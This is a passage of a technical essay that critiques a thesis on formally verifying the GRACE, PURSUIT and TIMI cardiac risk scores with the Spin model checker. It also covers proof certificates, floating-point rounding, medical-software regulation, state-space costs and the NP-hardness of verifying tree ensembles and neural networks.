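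This check tests only 460 patients, so it doesn't prove that the model is correct for all patients. It also compares labels rather than sums. In the example of the 50-year-old, the two possible sums differ by 14 points, so the label changes only if the threshold lies between them. If the possible sums are 90 and 104, the patient gets "low risk" either way, and the check misses the overlap. Comparing the Promela sum with the Python sum would catch every overlap or copying mistake that affects a tested patient's points.

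One extra line per input can extend the check to the whole range. Promela counts a true condition as 1 and a false one as 0, so a programmer can require that exactly one band fits:

```
assert((age < 40) + (age >= 40 && age <= 49) + ... + (age >= 90) == 1)
```

A gap between age bands makes the sum 0, and an overlap makes it 2. The assertion comes before the first `if` block and `select` runs over every whole year of age, so the check covers all ages regardless of which patients the hospital has seen.

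### Six rules from prior knowledge

The last check concerns medical content. Martins wanted rules from a clinician but could not consult one because of the pandemic, and instead wrote two rules for each score after reading the models. In words, they are:

| Score | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | Patients aged 90 or over in Killip class III or IV are high risk | Patients aged 50 or over with raised cardiac markers and ST depression are high risk |
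| PURSUIT | Patients under 50 are low risk | Patients aged 80 or over who are male or have at least one more symptom are high risk |
| TIMI | Patients under 65 need four of the six other factors to be high risk | Patients aged 65 or older need three of the six other factors to be high risk |

Spin reported no conflict with any of the rules. Because the rules came from the scores, these passes are little evidence of whether GRACE, PURSUIT or TIMI makes medical sense. They mainly check that the reading, the formulas and the translation are correct.

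The formulas use linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds words about time to ordinary logic. The first GRACE rule becomes:

```
always ((age >= 90 && killip >= 3) implies (eventually (high_risk == true)))
```

The rule needs "eventually" because the program chooses the age and Killip class several steps before it sets the label. "Always" applies the rule to every state on the path. In the notation of Promela's *LTL(1)* manual page, "always" is `[]` and "eventually" is `<>`.

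Round brackets matter as well. In the sample code, "always" covers only the condition and not the whole implication:

```
always (age >= 90 && killip > 2) implies (eventually high_risk == true)
```

This formula means "if the patient is 90 or over and in Killip class III or IV at every moment of the run, the label will be high risk". Promela variables start at 0, so the age is 0 at the first moment and the "if" part is false. The formula therefore holds for any score, even one that labels everybody low risk. The reported GRACE run probably did not use this formula, because Spin went through 182 million states and a search with these brackets would have ended almost at once. Martins places the brackets correctly for both GRACE rules in the list of all six rules.

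The PURSUIT rules look sound. The second rule's wording could also mean that all men are high risk, but its formula applies only to patients aged 80 or over. The factors other than age add up to at most 6 points. So if patients under 50 get no points for age and those aged 80 or over get all 12, both rules hold for any threshold from 7 to 13.

### The TIMI formulas do not match their wording

With a threshold of 4 points, both rules are true as worded, because patients aged 65 or over already have one point for their age.

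The formulas require only that four factors, or three, are enough, whereas "need" means that fewer are not enough. A score that labelled everyone high risk would therefore satisfy both formulas but break both rules as worded. Reversing the implications would test the wording. For example, if a patient under 65 is high risk, then at least four of the other factors must be present.

The second formula has a more serious fault. The words refer to patients aged 65 or older, but the printed formula begins with `age<65`, so it requires patients under 65 with three factors to be high risk. Such a patient has 3 points, so with a threshold of 4 Spin should have returned a counterexample. A threshold of 3 would make the formula true but contradict the wording of the first rule, under which three factors are not enough for a patient under 65, so no threshold satisfies both.

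Turning `age<65` into `age>=65` would not be enough to repair it. The formula lists the possible combinations of three factors with "or" between them, and "and" binds more tightly than "or". The age condition therefore applies only to the first combination on the list, and all the others apply to patients of any age. The first TIMI formula has the same fault, but there it does no harm, since a patient with four factors has at least 4 points at any age. Counting the factors avoids the long list altogether:

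```
(age >= 65 && factors >= 3) implies (eventually (high_risk == true))
```

Here `factors` is the number of "yes" answers to the other six questions. The program would have to compute this number in the same step as it chooses the last answer.

Martins may have run the correct formula, with the mistakes introduced when it was copied into the thesis. The state count for the TIMI rule check also looks odd. It is 1,540, against 12,800 for the search for missing labels, although both cover the same patients and adding a rule of this kind should not reduce the number of states. Either the figure is another misprint or the check ended early.

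### Recomputing the GRACE rules

Both GRACE formulas match their wording, which leaves checking whether the score satisfies them. Martins gives points only for the three age bands in the sample code, and those points differ from the 18, 36 and 91 listed in *Machine learning models’ assessment*. Nobody can recompute the result exactly without the rest of the points.

The other table can still show whether the rules are plausible. The first two columns below describe patients who meet a rule's condition but otherwise have the lowest possible risk. High blood pressure adds no points because low pressure is the danger sign in these patients. The third column describes a more ordinary patient who meets the second rule's condition.

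| Input | Rule 1, lowest sum | Rule 2, lowest sum | Rule 2, ordinary patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 90: 91 points | 50: 36 points | 50: 36 points |
| Killip class | III: 43 | I: 0 | I: 0 |
| Raised cardiac markers | No: 0 | Yes: 15 | Yes: 15 |
| ST-segment deviation | No: 0 | Yes: 30 | Yes: 30 |
| Cardiac arrest | No: 0 | No: 0 | No: 0 |
| Creatinine (mg/dl) | 0.3: 2 | 0.3: 2 | 1.0: 8 |
| Systolic pressure | 210: 0 | 210: 0 | 130: 37 |
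| Heart rate | 65: 0 | 65: 0 | 80: 7 |
| **Sum** | **136** | **83** | **133** |

All three patients fall below 145 and would be labelled low risk, so both rules fail on this table. The 90-year-old is an unlikely patient, but raising the creatinine to a normal 1.0 only brings the sum to 142. The second rule misses by 62 points in the extreme case and by 12 in the ordinary one.

The age points in the thesis are even lower, which makes a pass harder to explain. A 50-year-old would have 29 points, so the raised markers, the ST depression and the lowest values of the other inputs would have to add at least 116, but in the table above they add 47. For the first rule, Killip class III and the lowest values of the other inputs would have to add 65, but in the table they add 45.

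### What could explain the pass

Martins may have used a point table with quite different weights, as several exist. *GRACE scores or high-sensitivity troponin for timing of coronary angiography* calculates five versions of GRACE, which predict death in hospital, death within six months, or death or heart attack within six months. Martins describes a score for the last of these with the eight original inputs, but according to *Personalized Treatment of Patients with Coronary Artery Disease*, the GRACE model for that outcome has nine inputs, including a history of heart failure but not heart rate. This makes it harder to tell which points went into the program.

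The thesis may also contain a misprint in a rule or in the threshold. With the table above, the second rule holds only for thresholds of 83 or less, and a threshold that low is unlikely. A patient with the average age, heart rate, blood pressure and creatinine of the Coimbra group already has 99 points without any other risk factor, so such a threshold would have made most patients high risk. The GRACE program in the thesis labelled only about half of them high risk.

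A third possibility is that Spin never looked for violations. A run breaks an "eventually" rule only if it goes on forever without the promised event. Spin treats a finished program as one that repeats its last state forever, but it searches for such endless repetitions only when the search program is run with the option `-a`, as in `./pan -a`. This option is easy to confuse with the `-a` in `spin -a`, which writes the search program. Chalmers' *spin card*, a one-page summary of commands, shows both in its recipe for rules of this type.

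The commands printed in the thesis include `spin -a` but run the search program without its own `-a` option. They are for the search for missing labels, where leaving the option out is correct, and Martins gives no separate commands for the six rules. If Martins used the same commands for both, Spin would have reported zero errors for the GRACE rules however the score behaved. The output would have shown the omission. According to the Debian manual, it marks a skipped search for "acceptance cycles" (Spin's term for these repetitions) with a minus sign and the words "not selected".

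Spin also checks only one LTL formula per run, which the user picks with the option `-N`. Løvengreen advises disabling the other formulas in the file to avoid confusion about which one Spin is checking. Martins reports one set of running figures per score, although each score has two rules. Unless a single formula combined the two rules or the figures summarise two runs, one rule of each pair went unchecked.

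Rerunning the check could settle the matter. AI4Europe's *VERIFAI* page describes a downloadable package that contains Spin, the source code and an artificial patient. The original GRACE rule check took about four minutes. It is worth planting a fault in the program before trusting a pass. If its last lines are changed to label every patient low risk, both GRACE rules must fail, so if Spin still reports no errors, the run is not checking the rules.

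For a risk score, the simplest remedy is to do without temporal logic. A score runs once and stops, so it is enough to test each rule on the last line, after the program has set the label:

```
assert(!(age >= 90 && killip >= 3) || high_risk)
assert(!(age >= 50 && markers == 1 && st == 1) || high_risk)
```

Each line requires that the patient either does not meet the condition or is high risk. Spin checks assertions by default, without the `-a` option, and one run can test all the rules for a score. If the second GRACE rule is false, the replay will show the age, blood pressure and other values of a patient who breaks it, and a clinician can judge whether to change the score or the rule.

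## What a passed check guarantees and what it leaves open

When a check passes, the tool has proved one statement:

for every x in D: M(x) obeys the rule

Here D is the set of patient descriptions the tool covered, M is the description of the model the tool received, and the rule is the formula exactly as typed. A hospital also needs the program on its own computers to behave properly for every patient who comes in. Martins treats a passed check as guaranteeing this, writing that the design-time checks cover all input combinations "and henceforth all the patients". That follows only if every patient's values lie in D, the formula means what its author intended, M gives the same answers as the program in use (down to the rounding), and the tool made no mistake.

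### The range and the formula

A patient outside D gets a label that no proof covers. Martins advises blocking such values at the entry form, but a hospital system may also copy laboratory results straight from the electronic record, which bypasses the form. It is safer to put the test in the scoring function itself:

```
if not (18 <= age <= 110 and 0.1 <= creatinine <= 20):
    return "outside verified range"
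```

The limits in this test and those in the checker's input should come from the same file, so that nobody can change one without the other. The message must not look like "low risk", because a creatinine too high to score is a danger sign.

The test also catches some data-entry errors, such as a creatinine of 88 µmol/l entered as 88 mg/dl. It misses errors that still describe a possible patient. For example, if a nurse swaps an age of 72 and a heart rate of 68, both values are still within range.

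D contains only the values that the tool tested, so the GRACE result, which used ages in steps of 10 years, does not directly cover a 47-year-old.

The formula can also be wrong. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Winkler, Zsidai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the ideal specification, which is what the designer wants, from the revealed specification, which is how the system ends up operating. A checker compares the system's behaviour with a formula, which is only someone's attempt to write down part of the ideal specification. That attempt can easily go wrong, as in the printed TIMI rule for patients "65 or older", which began with `age<65`.

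Tests for vacuous rules and tests with planted faults find some of these mistakes. A clinician can also review a few concrete patients generated by a solver, including some whom the formula requires to be rated high risk and some whom it does not constrain. With the TIMI formula, these examples would soon have included someone under 65 with three risk factors, and the clinician would have objected.

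### The translation

The only evidence that Martins's Promela and Python programs agree is that they gave the same label to 460 patients.

A much stronger comparison takes little computation for a point score. Both programs only add points and compare the sum with a threshold, so comparing the points they give for each value of each input is enough. Martins's GRACE ranges contain 81 whole-number ages, 201 blood pressures, 221 heart rates, 41 creatinine values in tenths, four Killip classes and three yes/no inputs with two values each. These 554 comparisons would catch every copying error in the bands.

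Automatic translation, which Martins and colleagues suggest mainly for more complex models, would go further. For a point score, a short script could write both the Python and the Promela code from a single table. An error in that table would appear in both programs, and only checking the rules could reveal it.

GRACE is small enough to check without translating it. A simple loop can run the Python function on all 5.7 million patients in Martins's grid and test the rules on each result. This gives the same guarantee for the same grid, and it applies to the program in use. Translating a model into another language is useful when there are too many combinations to test one by one, so a solver has to check whole ranges at once.

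Whatever the method, M has to include every step between the entry form and the label. Programs often convert units, fill in missing values and rescale the inputs before passing them to the model. If M begins after those steps, a wrong conversion factor can change every label without affecting the proof.

### Rounding and floating-point arithmetic

Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, in a format called floating point, and they round after every operation. The result can depend on the order of the additions. In Python:

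```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3   gives   0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)   gives   0.6
```

Suppose a model adds weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for three risk factors and labels a patient high risk if the sum is above 0.6. In exact arithmetic, a patient with all three factors has a sum of exactly 0.6 and is low risk. SMT solvers usually work with exact numbers, so a solver would prove that this patient is low risk. A Python program that adds the weights from left to right would label the same patient high risk, because rounding makes the sum slightly larger than 0.6.

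GRACE points are whole numbers, which computers add exactly. The risk of error is in creatinine, because a value converted from µmol/l can land just below the edge of a band.

Tree ensembles have a similar problem. XGBoost stores measurements and thresholds with about seven significant digits, whereas Python normally uses about sixteen. In the shorter format, 1.2 becomes roughly 1.20000005. If a tree splits on whether creatinine is below 1.2, XGBoost rounds a patient's value of 1.2 the same way as the threshold, so the two are equal and the condition is false. A translated copy that keeps the patient's value at full precision compares 1.2 with 1.20000005, so the condition is true. The copy then sends the patient down the wrong branch, and the proof applies to a slightly different model from the one in use.

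There are three ways to close the gap:

- Use whole numbers throughout, for example creatinine in tenths of a mg/dl.
- Use a solver that reproduces floating-point rounding bit by bit, which is exact but usually much slower.
- Prove a slightly stronger rule, with a margin larger than any possible rounding error.

The margin needed to cover rounding error can be tiny. Suppose a rule requires the PURSUIT sum S to be at least 17 for some group of patients. If the absolute values of its thirty or so terms add up to less than 100, the rounding error at Python's usual precision stays below one trillionth. A proof in exact arithmetic that S is at least 17.000000001 therefore guarantees that the computed sum is at least 17.

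Neural networks sometimes need a larger margin because engineers store their weights at lower precision to fit them onto small devices. A proof for the original network does not automatically hold for the lower-precision copy, so one of the 46 studies that Newcomb and Ochoa review analyses the two together.

### Errors in the tool and proof certificates

SMT solvers are large programs, and testers have found inputs for which well-known solvers gave wrong answers. If a solver returns a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the risk model on that patient. A report that no counterexample exists can't be checked this way, because it gives no patient to run the model on.

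A proof certificate solves this problem. It is a record of the solver's reasoning, detailed enough for a second, much simpler program to check each step. Take the toy score and the rule that patients aged 50 or over with ST deviation are high risk. With A for the age points and B for the ST points, a patient who breaks the rule would have to satisfy three conditions:

```
A >= 1          (aged 50 or over)
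B = 2           (ST deviation present)
A + B <= 2      (labelled low risk)
```

Following the certificate, the second program adds the first two lines, which gives A + B ≥ 3 and contradicts the third. In a large model, a solver can take hours to find the right lines to add, but checking the addition is quick. Many SAT solvers can write certificates in a standard format, and researchers have proved some of the checking programs correct.

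A certificate covers only the reasoning that starts from the formula. If the script that turned the model into a formula left out a branch, the certificate will still pass.

Spin produces no such certificate when a check passes. The evidence for the pass is the completed search, so the user has to check the output for a warning that the search was incomplete, for instance because it reached its depth limit. A second tool, or the loop over all 5.7 million patients, can confirm the result independently.

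### Obeying the rules and predicting well

Even if all these conditions hold, the model may be a poor predictor. GRACE passed every check that Martins reported. On the study's 460 patients, all from Santa Cruz Hospital in Oeiras, Portugal, Martins and colleagues measured an accuracy of 55%, a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 53%. Accuracy is the share of all patients who got the right label. Sensitivity is the share of patients with an event (death or a heart attack) whom the score had labelled high risk, and specificity is the share of patients without an event whom it had labelled low risk. The published rates correspond to these numbers of patients:

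| | Had an event | Had no event |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 27 | 199 |
| Labelled low risk | 7 | 227 |

Only 12% of the patients labelled high risk had an event, and seven patients labelled low risk also had one. None of these 206 wrong labels breaks a rule that Martins checked, because the rules cover only a few groups of patients and don't refer to outcomes.

A program that labels everybody high risk would pass all the same checks, but its accuracy on these patients would be 7%.

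Accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that labels every patient low risk would be right for 93% of them and miss every event. Sensitivity and specificity are more informative, but with so few events the sensitivity is uncertain. With 27 of 34 events detected, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to GRACE. Martins describes a version that predicts death or heart attack within six months, but the data record events only within about a month, so some of the 199 apparent false alarms may have had an event later. The exact period is unclear because the text gives 33 events within 30 days, while the published rates are consistent only with 34. A later experiment in the thesis used a limit of 40 days, which could explain the extra event.

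PURSUIT and TIMI also passed their checks. Averaged over 50 random test groups drawn from the same patients, PURSUIT had a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 61%, while TIMI had 72% and 44%. The verification results would not help a hospital choose among the three scores.

### Wrong measurements, new patients and retrained models

A risk model uses the values someone enters, which may not be the patient's true values. On the point table used to recompute the GRACE rules, a 90-year-old in Killip class III with a systolic pressure of 130, a heart rate of 80, a creatinine of 1.0 and no other risk factors has 186 points and is high risk with a threshold of 145. If the doctor misses the fluid in the lungs and enters Killip class I, the sum falls to 143 and the label changes to "low risk". The rule that patients aged 90 or over in class III or IV are high risk still holds, because the program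 was given class I as the input.

A robustness rule can cover small errors, such as a blood pressure reading that is off by 5 mmHg, but covering a missed diagnosis would also force the model to give the same label to patients who really differ.

When the patient population changes, a model's predictions can get worse even though the proof still holds. Winkler and colleagues give the invented example of a model that predicts infections after knee replacement. Its developers train it on young, fairly healthy patients at a private clinic, and a public hospital then uses it on people with several other diseases. Any rule proved over all of D still holds at the hospital, because the proof does not depend on how common each kind of patient is, but the predicted risks may be badly wrong. Winkler and colleagues note that most real models for this infection have never been validated on outside data.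 The GRACE results above may also not describe patients treated today, since the 460 patients from Santa Cruz Hospital were admitted between 1999 and 2001. The remedy is to keep comparing predictions with outcomes for as long as the model is in use.

A proof also doesn't cover how doctors use the label. They may ignore it if the model raises too many alarms, or rely on it too much. The words "formally verified" next to a high-risk label could easily increase over-reliance, since a doctor might think they mean the label is probably right. Stating which rules the developers proved would be clearer.

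Retraining produces a new function, and the old proof does not apply to it. Even if the new model predicts better on average, it may have learned something like the asthma pattern from the latest records. Developers can store a digital fingerprint of the model file with each proof and have the release system block any model whose fingerprint has no matching proof. This forces them to rerun the checks after every change.

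Some proofs still hold after a model is changed. A hospital might adjust the constant 18.9294 in the PURSUIT formula to fit its own death rate. This shifts all predicted risks up or down but never changes their order, so every proven monotonicity rule still holds. But a rule that a certain group has a predicted risk of at least 10% may fail. For neural networks, Newcomb and Ochoa describe a method that lets both the weights and the inputs vary within set limits. Its result covers every network whose weights stay within those limits, but full retraining will often move them further.

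### What regulators ask for

The main rules for medical software in the United States and the European Union call for several kinds of evidence. A formal proof can supply some of it, but none of these rules requires one.

In the US, much depends on whether the software counts as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, lists four conditions under which software for health professionals is not a device:

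- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace of an electrocardiogram (ECG).
- It works with ordinary medical information about the patient.
- It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendation independently.

In an example close to the scores discussed here, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Software that uses the same inputs to predict an event in the next 24 hours is a device. FDA also holds that professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation when a decision is critical and time-sensitive. A GRACE calculator for planning care after discharge would therefore probably escape device regulation, but the same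 calculator probably would not if emergency doctors used it to decide on immediate treatment. If the calculator measured ST deviation directly from the ECG trace, it would be a device in both cases.

For software outside device regulation, the FDA recommends explaining the required inputs, the logic and the validation results in plain language, and pointing out missing or unexpected values. A developer could include the verified input range and the proved rules in that explanation.

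The most relevant document for devices is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The draft defines a model as a mathematical construct that generates a prediction from new data. This definition is wide enough to include GRACE, although many of the recommendations are aimed at machine learning.

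In the draft, FDA asks manufacturers to show how well a device performs in its target population and in subgroups, and suggests that data from at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also asks them to show that the intended users understand the output and can use it safely. A proof can establish neither, so it fits better in the parts of a submission that deal with software and risk. If the manufacturer lists "a patient in severe heart failure gets a low-risk label" as a hazard, a proved if-then rule is strong evidence that the software cannot cause it when the inputs are correct. FDA also warns that a model may wrongly rely on demographic information because one group was sicker in the training data. An equal-treatment check can show whether a model uses demographic inputs directly, but it may miss a model that relies on something correlated with them.

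Under the draft, manufacturers should also report any difference between the version they tested and the version they release, and assess how it affects safety. The fingerprint stored with each proof would help with this. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers planned retraining. Such a plan lets a manufacturer get specified future changes authorised in advance, and it could require every retrained model to pass the same formal checks before release.

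FDA guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may use other methods that satisfy the law. The agency encourages them to discuss new validation methods with it before they submit an application. That discussion is a good time to ask how much weight it would give to a formal proof.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including verification and validation, but lets them choose the method. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so an outside body has to assess it before sale. If a wrong decision could cause death, the software may be in class III, the highest. Formal methods are unlikely to count as the state of the art for risk models soon, since Newcomb and Ochoa found little real-world validation in the research they reviewed.

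The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds further duties for high-risk AI systems. An amendment has postponed these duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A model trained with XGBoost, such as GRACE 3.0, clearly counts as AI under the Act, but a fixed table of points may not.

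The Act requires manufacturers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds set in advance, and to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Proof that a model satisfies a robustness rule could support the robustness claim in the technical documentation, but manufacturers still need patient data to show that the model is accurate.

IEC 62304, the international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software, is the standard closest to the work described here. It classifies software by the harm a failure could cause, and requires manufacturers to write down what the software must do, verify it, and control every later change. Martins and colleagues object that the standard assumes human programmers specify the software's behaviour and can test it extensively, which does not fit a model learned from data. Formal rules partly address this objection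 because they give a learned model written requirements that a tool can check.

The standard also calls for tests that cover all software requirements, so a manufacturer should submit a proof alongside test results. For an assessor to rely on the proof, the file should contain each rule in words and as a formula, the input range, the model's fingerprint, the tool's version and settings, and the certificate or full search output. The file should also show that the same check fails when someone plants a fault in the model.

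## How states, memory and time grow with the model

The cost of a search that lists states one by one can be estimated before anyone starts it. For a risk score, a short formula is accurate enough:

states ≈ (v₁ × v₂ × ... × vₖ) × s

Here vᵢ is the number of values tried for input i, so the product in brackets is the number of possible patients, and s is the average number of states per patient. For GRACE, the ranges that Martins chose give 9 ages, 21 blood pressures, 23 heart rates, 41 creatinine values, 4 Killip classes and 3 yes/no inputs:

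9 × 21 × 23 × 41 × 4 × 2³ = 5,703,264 patients

### The measured runs

Martins ran all the checks on a computer with a laptop processor. The PURSUIT and TIMI grids below assume nine ages and the yes/no inputs named in their rules, four for PURSUIT and six for TIMI.

| Check | Score | Patients | States | States per patient | Memory (MB) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing labels | GRACE | 5,703,264 | 125,000,000 | 22 | 9,187 | 85.3 |
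| Missing labels | PURSUIT | 144 | 2,560 | 18 | 129 | 0.04 |
| Missing labels | TIMI | 576 | 12,800 | 22 | 130 | 0.04 |
| Two rules | GRACE | 5,703,264 | 182,000,000 | 32 | 13,150 | 235 |
| Two rules | PURSUIT | 144 | 3,600 | 25 | 129 | 0.04 |
| Two rules | TIMI | 576 | 1,540 | 3 | 130 | 0.03 |

In the search for missing labels, GRACE has about 10,000 times as many patients as TIMI but nearly the same number of states per patient. Almost all the growth in states therefore comes from the number of combinations of input values.

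A single patient's path is somewhat longer than 22 states. When Martins checked the 460 hospital patients one at a time, Spin needed an average of 34 states for GRACE, 27 for TIMI and 21 for PURSUIT, or about four per input. In the full search, patients with the same first few inputs share states until their inputs differ, which lowers the average. In the toy score, one patient's path has six states, but sharing reduces the total for all six patients from 36 to 25.

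From then on, two patients never share a state, even if they have the same number of points, because each state records all the inputs chosen so far. The numbers of possible input values therefore multiply.

The rule check on GRACE needed 46% more states than the search for missing labels. Spin marks each state to show whether an event required by the rule has yet to occur, so some states appear in two versions. The rule check also processed only about half as many states per second. The slower rate could mean that Martins did run the search program with its `-a` option, but evaluating the rule at every step also takes time.

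The formula also helps to explain the odd figure for the TIMI rules, which implies an average of three states per patient, too few to add the last points and set a label. If the exponent in the thesis is a misprint and the true figure is 15,400, the average becomes 27, close to the 25 for PURSUIT.

Memory use grows with the number of states. But the single-patient runs all used 129 MB, which Spin evidently reserves however small the search is. Verifying GRACE took 9,187 MB for 125 million states, or about 73 bytes per state.

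The thesis text understates the growth in time. According to the text, GRACE took about 100 times as long as the other scores in the search for missing labels and 200 times as long in the rule check, but the measured times give ratios of about 2,000 and at least 5,900. Even these ratios underestimate the growth for larger models, because the 0.04 seconds for the small scores is mostly overhead. PURSUIT and TIMI took equally long, for example, although TIMI has five times as many states. GRACE has about 49,000 times as many states as PURSUIT and 9,800 times as many as TIMI.

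### The cost of a finer grid or another input

Steps of 10 can miss mistakes in the bands, so it would be better to try every whole-number age, blood pressure and heart rate, and to try creatinine in steps of 0.01. That gives 81 × 201 × 221 × 401 × 4 × 2³, or about 46 billion patients. The table below shows how much time and memory this and some other changes would need, based on the speed and memory use measured in the search for missing labels.

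| Check on GRACE | Patients | States | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As run | 5.7 million | 1.25 × 10⁸ | 9.2 GB | 85 seconds |
| One more yes/no input | 11.4 million | 2.5 × 10⁸ | 18 GB | 3 minutes |
| One more input with 20 values | 114 million | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 184 GB | 28 minutes |
| Ten more yes/no inputs | 5.8 billion | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 9.4 TB | 1 day |
| Finer grid | 46 billion | 1.0 × 10¹² | 74 TB | 8 days |
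| Any two patients compared, original grid | 3.3 × 10¹³ pairs | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 52,000 TB | 15 years |

These are slight underestimates, since each new input also adds a few steps to every patient's path.

Widening a variable's range increases the number of states just as using finer steps does. Extending the creatinine range from 4.0 to 20 mg/dl would make the finer grid five times as large again, requiring about 370 TB of memory and 40 days.

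Memory becomes a limit long before time does. The GRACE search used about 108 MB more memory every second, so it would fill a computer with 32 GB in five minutes and a server with 1 TB in two and a half hours. A hospital could wait eight days for a design-time check, but a search that long would need 74 TB of memory, and very few hospitals have a machine with that much.

Spin stores every state it explores so that it can avoid exploring the same state twice. This saves a lot of work in a communication protocol, where many different sequences of events lead to the same state. If a risk score keeps all its inputs, different patients never lead to the same state, so storing states saves almost no work. A plain loop that discards each patient's data after scoring needs hardly any memory, though its running time still grows with the number of patients.

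The last row of the table applies to rules about any two similar patients, such as global robustness. A monotonicity rule for creatinine compares only neighbouring values, so it would make the search about twice as large.

### Growth that comes only from listing

The finer grid's 10¹² states are a poor measure of how hard the question is. GRACE adds separate points for each input, so the lowest possible score for a 90-year-old in Killip class III is the points for that age and class plus the lowest points each other input can give. Finding it takes eight lookups in the point table, as in the recomputation of the GRACE rules, and the answer holds for every age, pressure and creatinine value in the bands, however finely the hospital measures them.

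Listing every combination as a separate case hides this structure. Urban and Miné note that the first model checkers all worked this way, which severely limited the size of the systems they could handle. Symbolic model checking later introduced more compact descriptions that cover many states at once, as the formulas given to SAT and SMT solvers do.

The two approaches also scale differently with model size. Suppose an ensemble of 1,000 trees replaced the GRACE table, with the same inputs and about five steps per tree. Each patient's path would have about 5,000 states, and a search of the original grid would need roughly 2 TB of memory and five hours. Both figures grow only in proportion to the number of trees. A solver's work doesn't depend on how finely the grid is divided, but every tree adds branches to combine, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

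### Why no method is fast for every model

A better encoding can avoid the growth that comes from listing states, but some models are hard to verify with any known method. Researchers have shown this by translating 3-SAT, a hard problem, into questions about tree ensembles and neural networks.

A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", where each letter is either true or false. Solving it means deciding whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Checking a proposed choice is easy, but finding one that works may require trying a huge number of them. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for all 3-SAT problems would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method for 3-SAT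 exists.

The translation for tree ensembles comes from Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. They build one small tree for each clause. For a problem with 13 clauses, the tree for "A or not B or C" looks like this:

```
A yes? -- yes --> +1
  |
  no
  |
B yes? -- no ---> +1
  |
  yes
  |
C yes? -- yes --> +1
  |
  no
  |
 -13
```

Only the path on which the clause is false leads to -13. If all 13 clauses are true, the trees add up to +13. If even one is false, the sum is at most 12 - 13 = -1. If A, B and C are yes/no risk factors and a patient is labeled high risk when the sum is above zero, the rule "no patient is high risk" fails exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution, and any counterexample is a solution. A tool that could quickly check this rule for every tree ensemble could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT problem.

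Each tree in this construction makes at most three tests, and a person could check any one tree at a glance. The difficulty arises because trees share inputs, and a value that raises one tree's output can lower another's. The GRACE table avoids this because the points for each input do not depend on the other inputs.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, give a similar translation for neural networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a network can compute the clause "A or not B or C" as:

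```
clause = 1 - max(0, 1 - (A + (1 - B) + C))
```

The result is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds the results, and the sum equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true.

However, a network also accepts fractions. If every input is 0.5, the three parts of any clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true whether or not the problem has a solution. Katz and colleagues try to exclude such inputs by having the network compute, for each input x and a very small number ε,

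```
g = max(0, ε - x) + max(0, x - 1 + ε)
```

and requiring g to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this does not work, because g is 0 when x is 0.5, which the condition allows. Requiring g to be at least ε/2 repairs the proof, since it forces x to within ε/2 of either 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange showed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) that the problem stays hard for networks with a single layer and very simple rules. Their extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), fills another gap in the original proof. Katz and colleagues had not shown that a counterexample can always be written in a reasonable number of digits, which is necessary for it to be easy to check.

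*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that verification can remain hard when a network's weights are slightly random, like those that training produces, rather than exact values such as 1 and -1. The proof starts from 3-SAT problems in which either all clauses can be true at once or every assignment leaves at least a tenth false. The gap between the network outputs for these two cases grows with the number of clauses. Random noise of about 0.0005 on every weight also adds up as the network grows, but too slowly to close the gap, so the answer to the 3-SAT problem can still be determined from the noisy network.

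### What this means for a particular model

These proofs concern the worst case, and a trained model may be much easier to verify, as Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiments show that similar models can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. They first trained a model of 1,000 trees to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, and an optimisation program found the exact smallest changes to images that would flip the model's labels. They then trained another 1,000 trees, slightly deeper, on data that included images altered to fool the model. The new model was about as accurate, but the program was still searching after a day on a six-core machine.

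The simplest method for verifying neural networks considers two cases for every ReLU, positive input and negative input. A network with 300 ReLUs then has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than 10⁹⁰. Most cases never arise in practice. The solver that Katz and colleagues built for such networks had to fix, on average, at most about 70 ReLUs at a time, though some of its checks still ran out of time.

Many clinical models have another advantage in that they use few inputs. The standard hardness proofs need more inputs as the 3-SAT problem grows, while GRACE always has eight. According to *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019), the work for K trees with n leaves each is at most proportional to nᴷ, which is impractical for 100 trees. But for d inputs and m leaves in total, the work is also at most proportional to (2m)ᵈ, so when d is fixed, it grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's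 size.

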